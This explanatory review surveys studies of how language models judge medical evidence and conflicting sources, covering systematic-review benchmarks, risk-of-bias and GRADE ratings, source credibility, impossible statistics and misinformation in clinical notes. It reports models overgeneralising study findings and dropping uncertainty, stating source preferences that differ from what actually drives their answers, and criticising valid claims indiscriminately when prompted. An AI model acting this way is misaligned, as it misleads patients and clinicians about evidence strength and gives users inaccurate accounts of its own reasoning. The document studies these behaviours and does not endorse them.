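A third question compares continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths when untrained bystanders give CPR. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR, show a model answering "no difference" because none of the three trials had found a significant difference. The Cochrane reviewers pooled the trials and found survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with a plausible range of 1% to 46%.

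Pooling can reveal an effect that no single trial could confirm, because more patients make the estimate more precise. If the three trials had been equally precise and had each found a 21% improvement, each trial's plausible range would have run from 12% worse to 66% better. Combining them would narrow the range by a factor of about 1.7 (√3), just enough to exclude zero improvement. A model that counts verdicts would miss this effect because it would record each trial as a failure to find one, even though all three results point the same way.

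Nobody seems to have measured how often models count studies instead of weighing them. The MedEvidence results suggest that counting isn't their main problem, because accuracy didn't clearly depend on the number of studies. No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with only one study, where counting couldn't have caused the errors. A direct test could give a model one large trial and four small ones that disagree with it, then swap which side has the large trial.

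### What affected the scores

The models were more accurate when reviewers gave the evidence a higher GRADE rating. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. That is probably part of the explanation, but when the evidence is poor, the right answer is usually "uncertain effect", which models rarely choose. Their accuracy would therefore fall on these questions even if they read weak and strong studies equally well. Comparing questions that have the same right answer but different grades would separate the two explanations.

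DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also decided which studies supported the conclusion. For a question with a single study, that amounts to sorting the model's answers by whether they were right. Two clinicians who later checked a sample of DeepSeek V3's decisions agreed with them 74% of the time.

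Three common ways of improving a model did little to help:

- Reasoning: DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than DeepSeek V3. But a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's reasoning did better than the ordinary one.
- Size: models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) did much better than those with 7 billion, but still larger models gained little more.
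- Medical fine-tuning: extra training on medical text never improved a model's score and usually lowered it.

The result for medical fine-tuning may reflect how the models handle long documents more than their medical judgement. One medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, scored almost 25 percentage points higher when the researchers gave it only abstracts. Several medical models also often failed to answer in the required format.

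The researchers also prompted models to note each study's design and population and grade its evidence. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's score by nearly 20%. The prompt ranked studies mainly by type, which helps little when most are randomised trials and the problem is missing data or a small sample. Models also had to answer from their own summaries of the studies, which may have left out important details.

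Average accuracy across all the models ranged from 28% in psychology and neurology to 63% in cancer and blood diseases. The researchers don't explain the gap, and the questions are about treatments for patients, so we can infer little from it about how models would handle research on learning styles.

### How people do on the same questions

The human experts that Polzak and colleagues contrast with the models were the review teams that produced the correct answers, and they had months to work. For the 2026 version, the researchers also gave three clinicians 20 of the questions, with the same material the models had. The clinicians took about ten minutes per question and averaged 72% correct, with individual scores from 65% to 75%.

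That is only about nine points above DeepSeek V3, and 20 questions are too few to be sure the gap is real. But the clinicians' mistakes overlapped less than the models' did. For each question, at least one of the three clinicians answered correctly, whereas a random set of 20 would include about four that every model got wrong. Asking several models and taking the majority view may therefore help less than asking several people.

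### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A summary can also lose uncertainty that the original paper expressed. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin‐Yee (2025) analysed 4,900 summaries written by ten models, mostly of medical research. They checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the original text, for instance by leaving out details that limited its conclusions.

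Most of the models overgeneralised when summarising studies, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so at rates between 26% and 73%. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

News reports, including Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, described this as the models being five times more likely to oversimplify, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a rate of about 55% for the models, which is still a large difference but less than three times the human rate.

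According to Live Science, models overgeneralised about twice as often when asked to be accurate as when simply asked for a summary. One possible reason is that models associate accuracy with a confident, authoritative style, but the experiment didn't test this. The study tried only a few prompts, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*. Experts wrote the human summaries, which may not resemble those written for the general public. A more specific request, such as "keep the sample, the population and every 'may'", might work better.

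Many of these broad claims are what linguists call generics, which are statements about a whole category with no "some" or "most". Scientists write them too. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and warn that different audiences can interpret such sentences differently. A generic can be justified if many good trials support it. But a model that turns "reduced pain in 40 patients" into "reduces pain" is in effect describing a small study with GRADE's wording for high certainty.

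Models' tendency to drop uncertainty is therefore better documented than their tendency to count studies. Peters and Chin‐Yee measured the loss of uncertainty in summaries, and MedEvidence measured models' tendency to avoid the answer "uncertain effect". Both tests used models from early 2025 or earlier.

### Rating the risk of bias in trials

Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias before they grade the whole body of evidence. The current Cochrane tool, RoB 2, covers five possible sources of bias: how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whether patients got the intended treatment, whether data are missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Reviewers then give each trial an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

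Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, because raters can agree a lot by chance. Two raters who each call 80% of trials low risk and 20% high risk will agree on 68% of them even if they rate at random. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that they close:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these raters agreed on 84% of the trials, kappa would be 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

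*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of ratings for 50 trials: those in published reviews, those from a panel of three new human reviewers, and those from ChatGPT running on OpenAI's o3 in April and May 2025. The kappas here give partial credit for near misses.

| Raters compared | Same overall rating | Kappa |
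|---|---|---|
| Members of the human panel with one another | 70% | 0.56 |
| Review authors and the panel | 54% | 0.36 |
| o3 and the panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| o3 and the review authors | 36% | 0.14 |

The two human groups agreed on only 27 of the 50 trials, so no model could match both closely. The panel and o3 agreed on 23, just four fewer. A low kappa in such a study partly reflects how hard the trials are to rate. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) also found significant differences between Cochrane's ratings and those of three experienced reviewers.

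o3 was also harsher than the people. It rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the review authors, and only five of its 17 were among the panel's 11. GPT-4o seems to make the opposite mistake. Taneri, comparing it with Cochrane reviewers in 2025, found that it identified only 53% of high-risk studies but almost never gave that rating to others.

o3's harshness may seem to conflict with the MedEvidence finding that models trust weak studies too readily. But RoB 2 asks about each possible flaw, while a MedEvidence question asks only for a conclusion. A model may find flaws when a form asks for them and still ignore them when it answers the main question, much as models can correct a patient's false assumption and then give advice that relies on it. To check this, researchers would need to give the same model both tasks on the same trials.

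### Have newer models improved?

Results for newer models are better but hard to compare. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (September 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between GPT-5's overall RoB 2 ratings and people's, well above the 0.36 between the two human groups in Gandhi and colleagues' study. But o3-mini and even the long-outdated GPT-3.5 reached 0.42 to 0.44 in the GPT-5 study, whereas the more capable o3 reached only 0.06 in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026). The GPT-5 study probably used trials that were easier to rate or human ratings that were easier to match. The improvement from o3-mini to GPT-5 is more convincing because both models rated the same trials.

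Even in that study, agreement was much lower on how the outcome was measured and whether results were selectively reported than on the other three problems. A model can find how many patients dropped out by reading the paper, but to detect selective reporting it has to compare the paper with the researchers' original plan, which may be missing or vague.

The same difference between looking something up and judging it appears with another checklist, STROBE, which lists what a report of an observational study should include. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on it. Both models agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items but less often on complex questions about methods.

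There don't seem to be any published MedEvidence results for the leading models of late 2026. The only model added for the 2026 version, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, scored about 55%, below the best models from the year before. GPT-OSS is a much smaller model from August 2025, so its score doesn't show how today's strongest models would do.

### Assigning GRADE ratings

People can agree fairly well on GRADE ratings, at least within one team. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), one reviewer rated evidence alongside each of three colleagues, with kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A program that applies GRADE's rules automatically matched 63% of human ratings on 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. It was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it assessed by the number of participants, but 73% accurate on risk of bias.

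Language models did much worse in the largest test. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale like GRADE's. Among the 16 that gave usable answers, median accuracy was 22%, slightly worse than random guessing. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute while reading a claim, was right about 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models carry information about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect.

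Comparing 22% with 47% exaggerates the difference. Answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time. The classifier's training examples showed that "low" was common, but the models didn't have this information. It is fairer to compare how well each ranked the claims from weak to strong. The classifier's ranking had a correlation of about 0.34 with the assigned grades, and the models' stated grades had a correlation of about zero. So the activations contained some information that the stated grades lacked, but it came largely from the wording of the claims and didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems.

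The grades are also a poor stand-in for real GRADE ratings. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh sorted into three bands by an automatic risk-of-bias score. The models saw only a sentence stating the finding, with nothing about the trial's methods. A human expert couldn't have graded most of these claims either. The study gives good reason to distrust a model's grade of a bare claim, but it doesn't show how well models grade evidence they can read.

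Judging the strength of a body of studies is difficult partly because a GRADE rating depends on choices that reviewers can't settle from the studies. Suppose the trials show that a drug prevents between one and nine heart attacks per 1,000 people. Reviewers can be quite certain that it has some benefit, but much less certain that it prevents at least five, which might be the smallest benefit worth the side effects. In a January 2026 article for the EBHC Conference, Gordon Guyatt, who helped create GRADE, lists this threshold among the things a human reviewer must specify and check. His group is building an AI tool to assess certainty, but he writes that AI cannot yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires.

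The GRADE Working Group is also developing GRADErater, a program that will support ratings with fixed decision rules. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* (2026) proposes a calculation GRADErater could use to tell whether the main problem is that studies disagree or that they have too little data. Fixed rules would make ratings easier to check, but someone would still have to judge each trial's risk of bias, where both models and people disagree most.

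## What do models go by when the sources in front of them disagree?

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. If someone asks whether aspartame causes cancer, the search may return a news report about a worrying study, a statement from the sweetener industry and a page from a food regulator. These documents disagree, and most only describe other people's research. The model can't grade the studies as a Cochrane reviewer would, because it doesn't have them.

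When sources disagree, a model can use source cues, which are features such as a source's type, track record or style that may affect how much the model relies on it. Some cues are good guides to the truth, but others are easy to fake. To find out which cues affect a model's answer, researchers usually change one, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes.

### Relevance counted more than references

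In an early test, Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), five models from 2023 were shown pairs of web passages that gave opposite answers to a controversial question. The models had to answer yes or no using only the text. A passage's win rate was the percentage of its pairings in which the model sided with it.

The researchers then edited the passages. Changes that people tend to find convincing, such as adding scientific references, made little difference or lowered the win rate. But when they added an opening line to say the text was about the question, which any website owner can do, the win rate rose substantially.

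Relevance is a reasonable thing to go by, and references are a weak sign of quality, since a page can cite ten poor studies. The models also had little else to use, because the researchers had left out web addresses and dates, so a model often couldn't tell a regulator's page from a blog. In their aspartame example, the passage arguing against a link to cancer quotes spokespeople for the sweetener and drinks industries, which a careful reader would take into account.

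Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings had little to do with which passages their answers agreed with. Later studies have found similar gaps between how a model rates a source and how much the model relies on that source.

### Government, newspapers and individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented facts and sources to isolate the effect of who makes a claim. A model might see two tables that give different nationalities for the same fictional woman, one from a fictional civil registry and the other from a random username. Its training data contained nothing to show which was right. The researchers tested 13 open models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

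The researchers measured how much a model's answer changed when they added the sources. Suppose the model gives the first nationality a 50% probability when neither table has a source. If that rises to 65% when the first table comes from the registry and the second from the social media user, the model favours the registry by 15 percentage points. They ran every comparison in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first or last.

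All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers also had more influence. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

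The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. The answers usually showed the same preference more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons a clear preference reversed. A chatbot's answer about which sources it relies on may therefore be wrong.

### Copies can outweigh a better source

Schuster and colleagues then gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, and repeated the users' claim in three ways. They measured how far this moved the average model's preference.

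| How the social media claim appeared | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from different users | 34 points |
| One table that named both users as its source | 6 points |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, all the models switched to it, even when both tables came from the same user. When it appeared in one table with two named users, they stayed with the government's claim. So repeating the text had a large effect, and adding a person had hardly any. The second person should have mattered more, because they may have checked the fact independently, while a second copy adds no evidence.

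This could matter a lot for popular myths. If twenty supplement shops copy the same paragraph about turmeric, a search may return several of the copies beside a single systematic review. The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer with a copy as without one. They kept an unchanged version of the model for comparison and trained the new version to minimise

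0.2 × D(old answer without the copy, new answer without the copy) + 0.8 × D(old answer without the copy, new answer with the copy).

D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first part keeps the model's ordinary answers from changing, and the second penalises the model when adding a copy changes its answer.

The researchers trained the model with newspapers and named people as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, using a prompt that told it to consider credibility. Before training, repeating a claim that had no source moved the model 45.9 points away from a government agency's claim. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, a 79% reduction. The model kept about 73% of its preference for a government source over no source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

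The training makes a model more consistent, but it also preserves whatever ranking the model had before, including any mistakes. The test was also simple, because a program could have solved the problem by deleting duplicate tables. Real web pages reword one another, so they are harder to match.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tests the related idea of grouping retrieved documents by the origin of their information before the model writes an answer. The researchers supplied the groupings themselves, but a search system would have to work them out, for instance by detecting that six news stories all come from one press release.

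### Swapping two sources' track records

A source's type is only a rough guide to its reliability, and its track record is more informative. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether 13 models use track records in 500 fictional scenarios written for the study. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases, and the other in four.

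The researchers then swapped the two track records and left everything else unchanged. If the second observer says "lower", the measure is

shift = share of "lower" answers when the second observer has the better record − share of "lower" answers when the first does.

The shift is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the better record and 0 for one that ignores the records. In separate chats, the researchers also asked the models which observer had the better record. The table gives results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last two columns show how many percentage points the choice moved when a second report came from a separate observation instead of relaying the same observation, and when the researchers changed the order of the reports.

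| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when records swapped | Effect of a separate observation | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 | 59 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 75 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 27 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 42 | 0 |

All six models could nearly always tell which observer had the better record, but how often this changed their answer ranged from never for Qwen3.8-27B to always for GPT-6 Sol.

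Zhang and colleagues don't mark either answer as correct. If both cabinets were equally likely beforehand, the better observer's answer would be right about seven times in eight, because an observer who is right half the time adds no information to a two-way choice. But each scenario also includes a trusted record of the earlier situation, such as where the binder was that morning. A model that relied on that record would show no shift, and relying on it could be sensible if binders rarely move. The zeros are therefore strong evidence that a model didn't use the track records, but weaker evidence that its answers were wrong.

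The comparison between companies also isn't quite fair, because the Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off while the commercial models used their providers' settings. That difference could explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol.

The researchers also varied "evidence quality", by which they mean whether a photograph, log or other record identifies the object fully or only partly. This shifted the models' choices by at most 15 points. The result doesn't show how models would weigh a large trial against a small survey.

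### Independent reports

Two reports are worth more than one only if they come from separate observations. Most of the models responded to this distinction. GPT-5.4, which hardly used track records, moved by 75 points when a second report came from a separate observation.

Simply repeating a report moved most of the models by seven points or less. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7, which moved 17 points towards the repeated claim, and GPT-6 Sol, which apparently moved 23 points away from it. These effects are much smaller than those Schuster and colleagues found. That may be partly because many of the models are newer, but the scenarios also spell out which observation each message passes on, which web pages rarely do.

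A model can rely so heavily on one good cue that it neglects another. When the researchers varied track record and independence together, GPT-6 Sol chose almost entirely by track record, and independence shifted its choices by less than one point.

### Telling a model how to weigh sources

Zhang and colleagues tried to change these habits in three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question. The added text was either irrelevant filler, a restatement of the facts about each source, the same facts set out as a ledger, or the ledger plus a rule. The rule was to consider track records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support. The table shows how many points each model shifted when the track records were swapped, this time across all 500 scenarios.

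| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more. The smallest model's use of track records didn't change, although the rule increased its response to independent evidence from 36 to 58 points. Organising the facts as a ledger added little to the use of track records.

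The rule names most of the cues that the researchers measured, so the large models' improvement shows that they can follow an instruction about sources. A user could give a chatbot a similar rule, but it would be less useful because web pages seldom include a count of how often their authors have been right.

Qwen3.5-27B's answers tended to agree with the later report, perhaps because it was closest to the question. Even adding irrelevant filler cut this order effect from 42 points to 16. Reversing the order of the documents and asking again is an easy way to check for this problem.

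### Statistics that can't be true

A source can also give reasons to believe it, such as a description of its data and method. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check that those reasons make sense. They showed six models simulated workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates of the same number, then asked each model for its own estimate.

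In one chat, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. Three sources give figures averaging about 82%. An analyst who studied 2,400 accounts says 49%, and in one version of the message gives a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossible with 2,400 accounts, because chance alone produces a margin of about two percentage points either way. Shrinking the margin to 0.03 points would take more than ten million accounts.

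The researchers calculated how far each model relied on the dissenting source:

reliance = (model's estimate − consensus) / (dissenter's estimate − consensus).

A score of 0 means that the model kept to the consensus, and 1 means that it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious, then gave the analyst's work "significant weight" and estimated 52% to 55%. Its reliance was therefore between

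(55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82 and (52 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.91.

Sonnet's average was only slightly higher with valid statistics (0.72) than with impossible ones (0.64). Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 and 0.67. Compared with a message that described the method but gave no statistics, adding impossible statistics increased the dissenter's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, across the models and subjects.

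Impossible statistics shouldn't make a source *more* persuasive than no statistics at all. It's still reasonable to give the analyst some weight, because the other sources gave little or no account of how they got their numbers, and the interval could be a slip in otherwise sound work.

### Could the models have spotted the problem?

Pradhan and Goley argue that the models could detect the false statistics but didn't use that ability when comparing sources. The evidence for this varies a lot across their three subjects.

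The models nearly always noticed the impossible interval when asked to review the analyst's claim on its own. In the group chat, the strongest models also seem to have discounted the false numbers, though they didn't penalize the analyst for them. Across all the investment chats, the analyst gained no more than one percentage point of influence over Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 by giving impossible statistics rather than none.

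The marketing example was much harder for the models. A company advertised in seven of 14 regions, and the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the analyst's method can't produce a p-value below about 0.0003. The models explained this flaw in at most 23% of reviews, even when they saw the claim alone. They therefore failed to discount the claim in a group chat more because they lacked the knowledge to spot the flaw than because they didn't use what they knew.

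The public health example supports the argument best. An epidemiologist reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures too noisy to correlate that strongly. Five of the six models identified the flaw in at least 75% of reviews. But in the group chats, all six gave the epidemiologist more influence when the reported correlation was the impossible 0.97 than when it was a valid 0.71. The higher number looked like stronger evidence, and changing the number was enough to increase the epidemiologist's influence.

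When the analyst used real statistical terms that didn't suit the question, most models gave the claim little more weight than a bare assertion. This suggests that models respond to some of the content of a method, not just to technical-sounding language. They were much worse at checking whether the numbers fit the method.

### What the probes found

Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They trained each probe on messages about one subject, tested it on messages about another, and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

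When the models read the dissenter's claim in a group chat, a probe for whether the method was appropriate scored 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56, compared with averages of 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the claim on its own. So in the group chat, the activations still contained clear information about the method, but the probes could no longer find the information about the statistics.

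The higher scores for isolated claims need some care because the researchers counted consistent reversals as successes. Probes transferred between public health and another subject usually sorted the claims the wrong way round, which suggests that the models had a different signal for each kind of error rather than a general signal for impossible numbers. The researchers also accept that their probes could have missed a more complex signal that survived in the group chats.

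### Why warnings made models more sceptical of everything

Pradhan and Goley tested whether prompting could make models rely less on impossible statistics. A general request to think critically made no meaningful difference. An instruction to verify that each source's numbers were consistent reduced reliance on impossible statistics in some models, but usually reduced reliance on valid ones by a similar amount.

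A model asked to look for faults may object even when there are none. When the six models reviewed claims on their own, they criticised every valid claim as well as every false one. A model that objects to everything can't use its objections to decide which source to discount. Similarly, a warning about false assumptions made Gemini 2.5 Pro challenge many questions about cancer that contained none.

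The researchers also tried a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They conclude that even this produced general scepticism, but their figures are more encouraging. The table gives average reliance on the dissenter.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
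| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, the gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones widened for every model. GPT-5.4 cut its reliance on impossible statistics nearly in half and hardly changed its reliance on valid ones. The two larger Claude models relied less on impossible statistics, but also considerably less on valid ones. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo relied more on valid statistics, but their reliance on impossible ones hardly fell or even rose.

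The checklist isn't a practical remedy, because whoever writes it has to know the error in advance, but it suggests that models can use specific checks better than a general warning. A separate program could run some of these checks, such as comparing a confidence interval with the sample size.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether 20 models accept false medical claims more readily in some kinds of document than in others (*The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026). In this study, mentioned earlier, the models accepted misinformation about a third of the time, even though the prompts asked them to look for incorrect information.

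*Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, the New York health system that led the research, describes three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. In one altered note, the false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk.

The researchers also added fallacious arguments to the prompts, such as that many people support the claim. The figures below come from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, a report for the German technology site heise, and from Science-Based Medicine, a blog about medical evidence.

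| Type of text or argument | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All texts, neutral prompt | 32% |
| Hospital notes, neutral prompt | 46% |
| Reddit posts, neutral prompt | 9% |
| All texts, endorsed by a senior clinician | 35% |
| All texts, with a warning of serious consequences if ignored | 34% |
| All texts, supported by many people | about 12% |

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's wording influences these models more than its truth does. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit posts is not good evidence for this, because the notes and posts contained different false claims. According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, physicians made up the recommendations in the notes but chose the Reddit examples from rumours already in circulation. Common rumours have often been debunked online, unlike advice invented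 for a study. Some of the invented advice also sounds harmless, such as avoiding citrus before a blood test.

The cases written by physicians add to this doubt. They were meant to be clinically realistic, but the same summary reports that models seldom accepted the false claims in them. If a professional style were enough to mislead a model, models should have accepted these claims often too. A direct test would put the same false claim into both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

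The fallacious arguments allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers tested the same claims with and without them. A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only about three points. An appeal to popularity lowered it by almost 20, perhaps because phrases such as "many people say" often accompany bad arguments in the training data. Such phrases might also make models reject good advice, but the study couldn't test this because every case contained a false claim.

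Results also varied greatly between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B accepted more than 60%. GPT-4o did badly in tests where a user took a myth for granted, so its low rate here is probably due partly to being asked to look for errors. Hospitals would not usually ask for that when they have a model summarise a note, so the model might accept more false advice.

Omar suggests that hospitals use the study's data to measure how often a model passes on false claims before they adopt it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a remedy that two Cambridge psychologists proposed in a commentary. Developers would fine-tune a model on false health claims while explicitly instructing it to produce misinformation. The psychologists hope the model would connect the false claims with that instruction and be more likely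 to reject them when asked to be helpful. They base the idea on work with other kinds of bad behaviour, and it still needs testing on medical claims.

### When trusting an institution is reasonable

A civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to have someone's date of birth right. If a model can't check the fact and has no other information about the sources, it should favour the registry. So the ranking in Schuster and colleagues' study is mostly sensible for the facts they tested. Schuster and colleagues support trust in institutions in general, but note that lobbyists can influence institutions and that members of marginalised groups may know things that official accounts leave out.

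Trust in a source should also depend on what its writers could have known. A discharge note is usually the best source on which drugs a patient received, because the staff who wrote it were there. But whether cold milk treats a bleeding oesophagus is a general medical question, and being there gave the staff no special knowledge of the answer. The model can check that claim against other knowledge. If it defers to the note on both questions, it mistakes access to a patient's records for evidence that a treatment works.

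Track records are a better guide than source type because they show how often a particular source has been right. But the 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study all used source type without being told to, while several Qwen models ignored track records even though they could compare them correctly. This may be because models pick up general associations with governments and newspapers during training, but have to work out what an unfamiliar track record implies. That is only a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

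The public health example is the best evidence that style can replace substance, since the two versions of the message differed by only two digits. But which style is more misleading can depend on the question. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested older models on false passages in six styles. Formal, objective writing misled the models more on questions that took one step to answer, while narrative, subjective writing misled them more on questions that took several.

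Popular health myths can benefit from several of these weaknesses at once. A supplement company can publish the same claim on many sites, address the customer's exact question and quote a precise figure from a poor study. A systematic review may appear only once in the search results, use cautious language and have a title that few customers would search for.

None of these researchers tested that situation directly. They could do so by swapping the study designs, as in the learning styles example, so that a large randomised trial opposes several web pages based on one small survey.

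## How could a model learn which claims are well supported from mixed training text?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text whether or not it's true. If a thousand web pages say children learn best in their preferred learning style and fifty say they don't, the myth is usually the better prediction. Yet the chatbots in the neuromyth study rejected about three-quarters of the myths when they were stated on their own. Post-training probably helped, but developers can't write examples for every false belief about food or the brain. So pretraining probably teaches models something about which claims are well supported, or at least about which ones people have debunked.

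A model could learn which claims are well supported from how often a claim appears, how well it fits with other claims, or whether other text confirms what its source says. Most experiments on these ideas use arithmetic or invented facts, because researchers need to control what the training text contains.

### How often a claim appears

How often a claim appears in the training text has a large effect on whether a model learns it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the pretraining text, and that this link emerges early in pretraining and grows stronger. Learning from frequency works well for facts that nobody disputes, such as the capital of France, but it favours the myth on subjects where the myth is more common.

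A model that learns only how often claims appear can still give right answers, because it predicts text in context. Suppose 900 pages repeat a myth and 100 refute it, and the phrase "is it true that" appears in 80 of the refutations but only 20 of the other pages. The myth is nine times as common as the refutation overall, but the refutation is four times as common on pages with that phrase. A model that copied these frequencies would reject the myth when asked directly whether it was true, but repeat it when a teacher asked for worksheets. This matches the results of the neuromyth study, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

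Such a model would do badly on a supplement that many shops praise and no one has bothered to refute.

### When the wrong answers disagree

The right answer to a question is usually the same wherever it appears, while wrong answers can vary. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether this consistency helps models learn the right answer. The latest version withdraws several claims from the original, which appeared in March 2026.

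Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including factoring and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set, the errors were random, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

The usual test for such models is whether they assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to one wrong answer. This can be misleading. Suppose half the training examples give the correct answer and the other half are split equally between four errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct answer wins every comparison by four to one, even though the model has learned only how often each answer appears.

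Krestnikov therefore counted all the errors that could have appeared:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)).

The model that copies frequencies now scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, so only a score above 0.5 shows a preference for the correct answer. The table gives average scores for problems in the training text. The last column includes only problems where the right and wrong answers are the same length, because models give shorter answers a higher probability.

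| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors counted | Random errors, only the one in the training text counted | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 49.3% |

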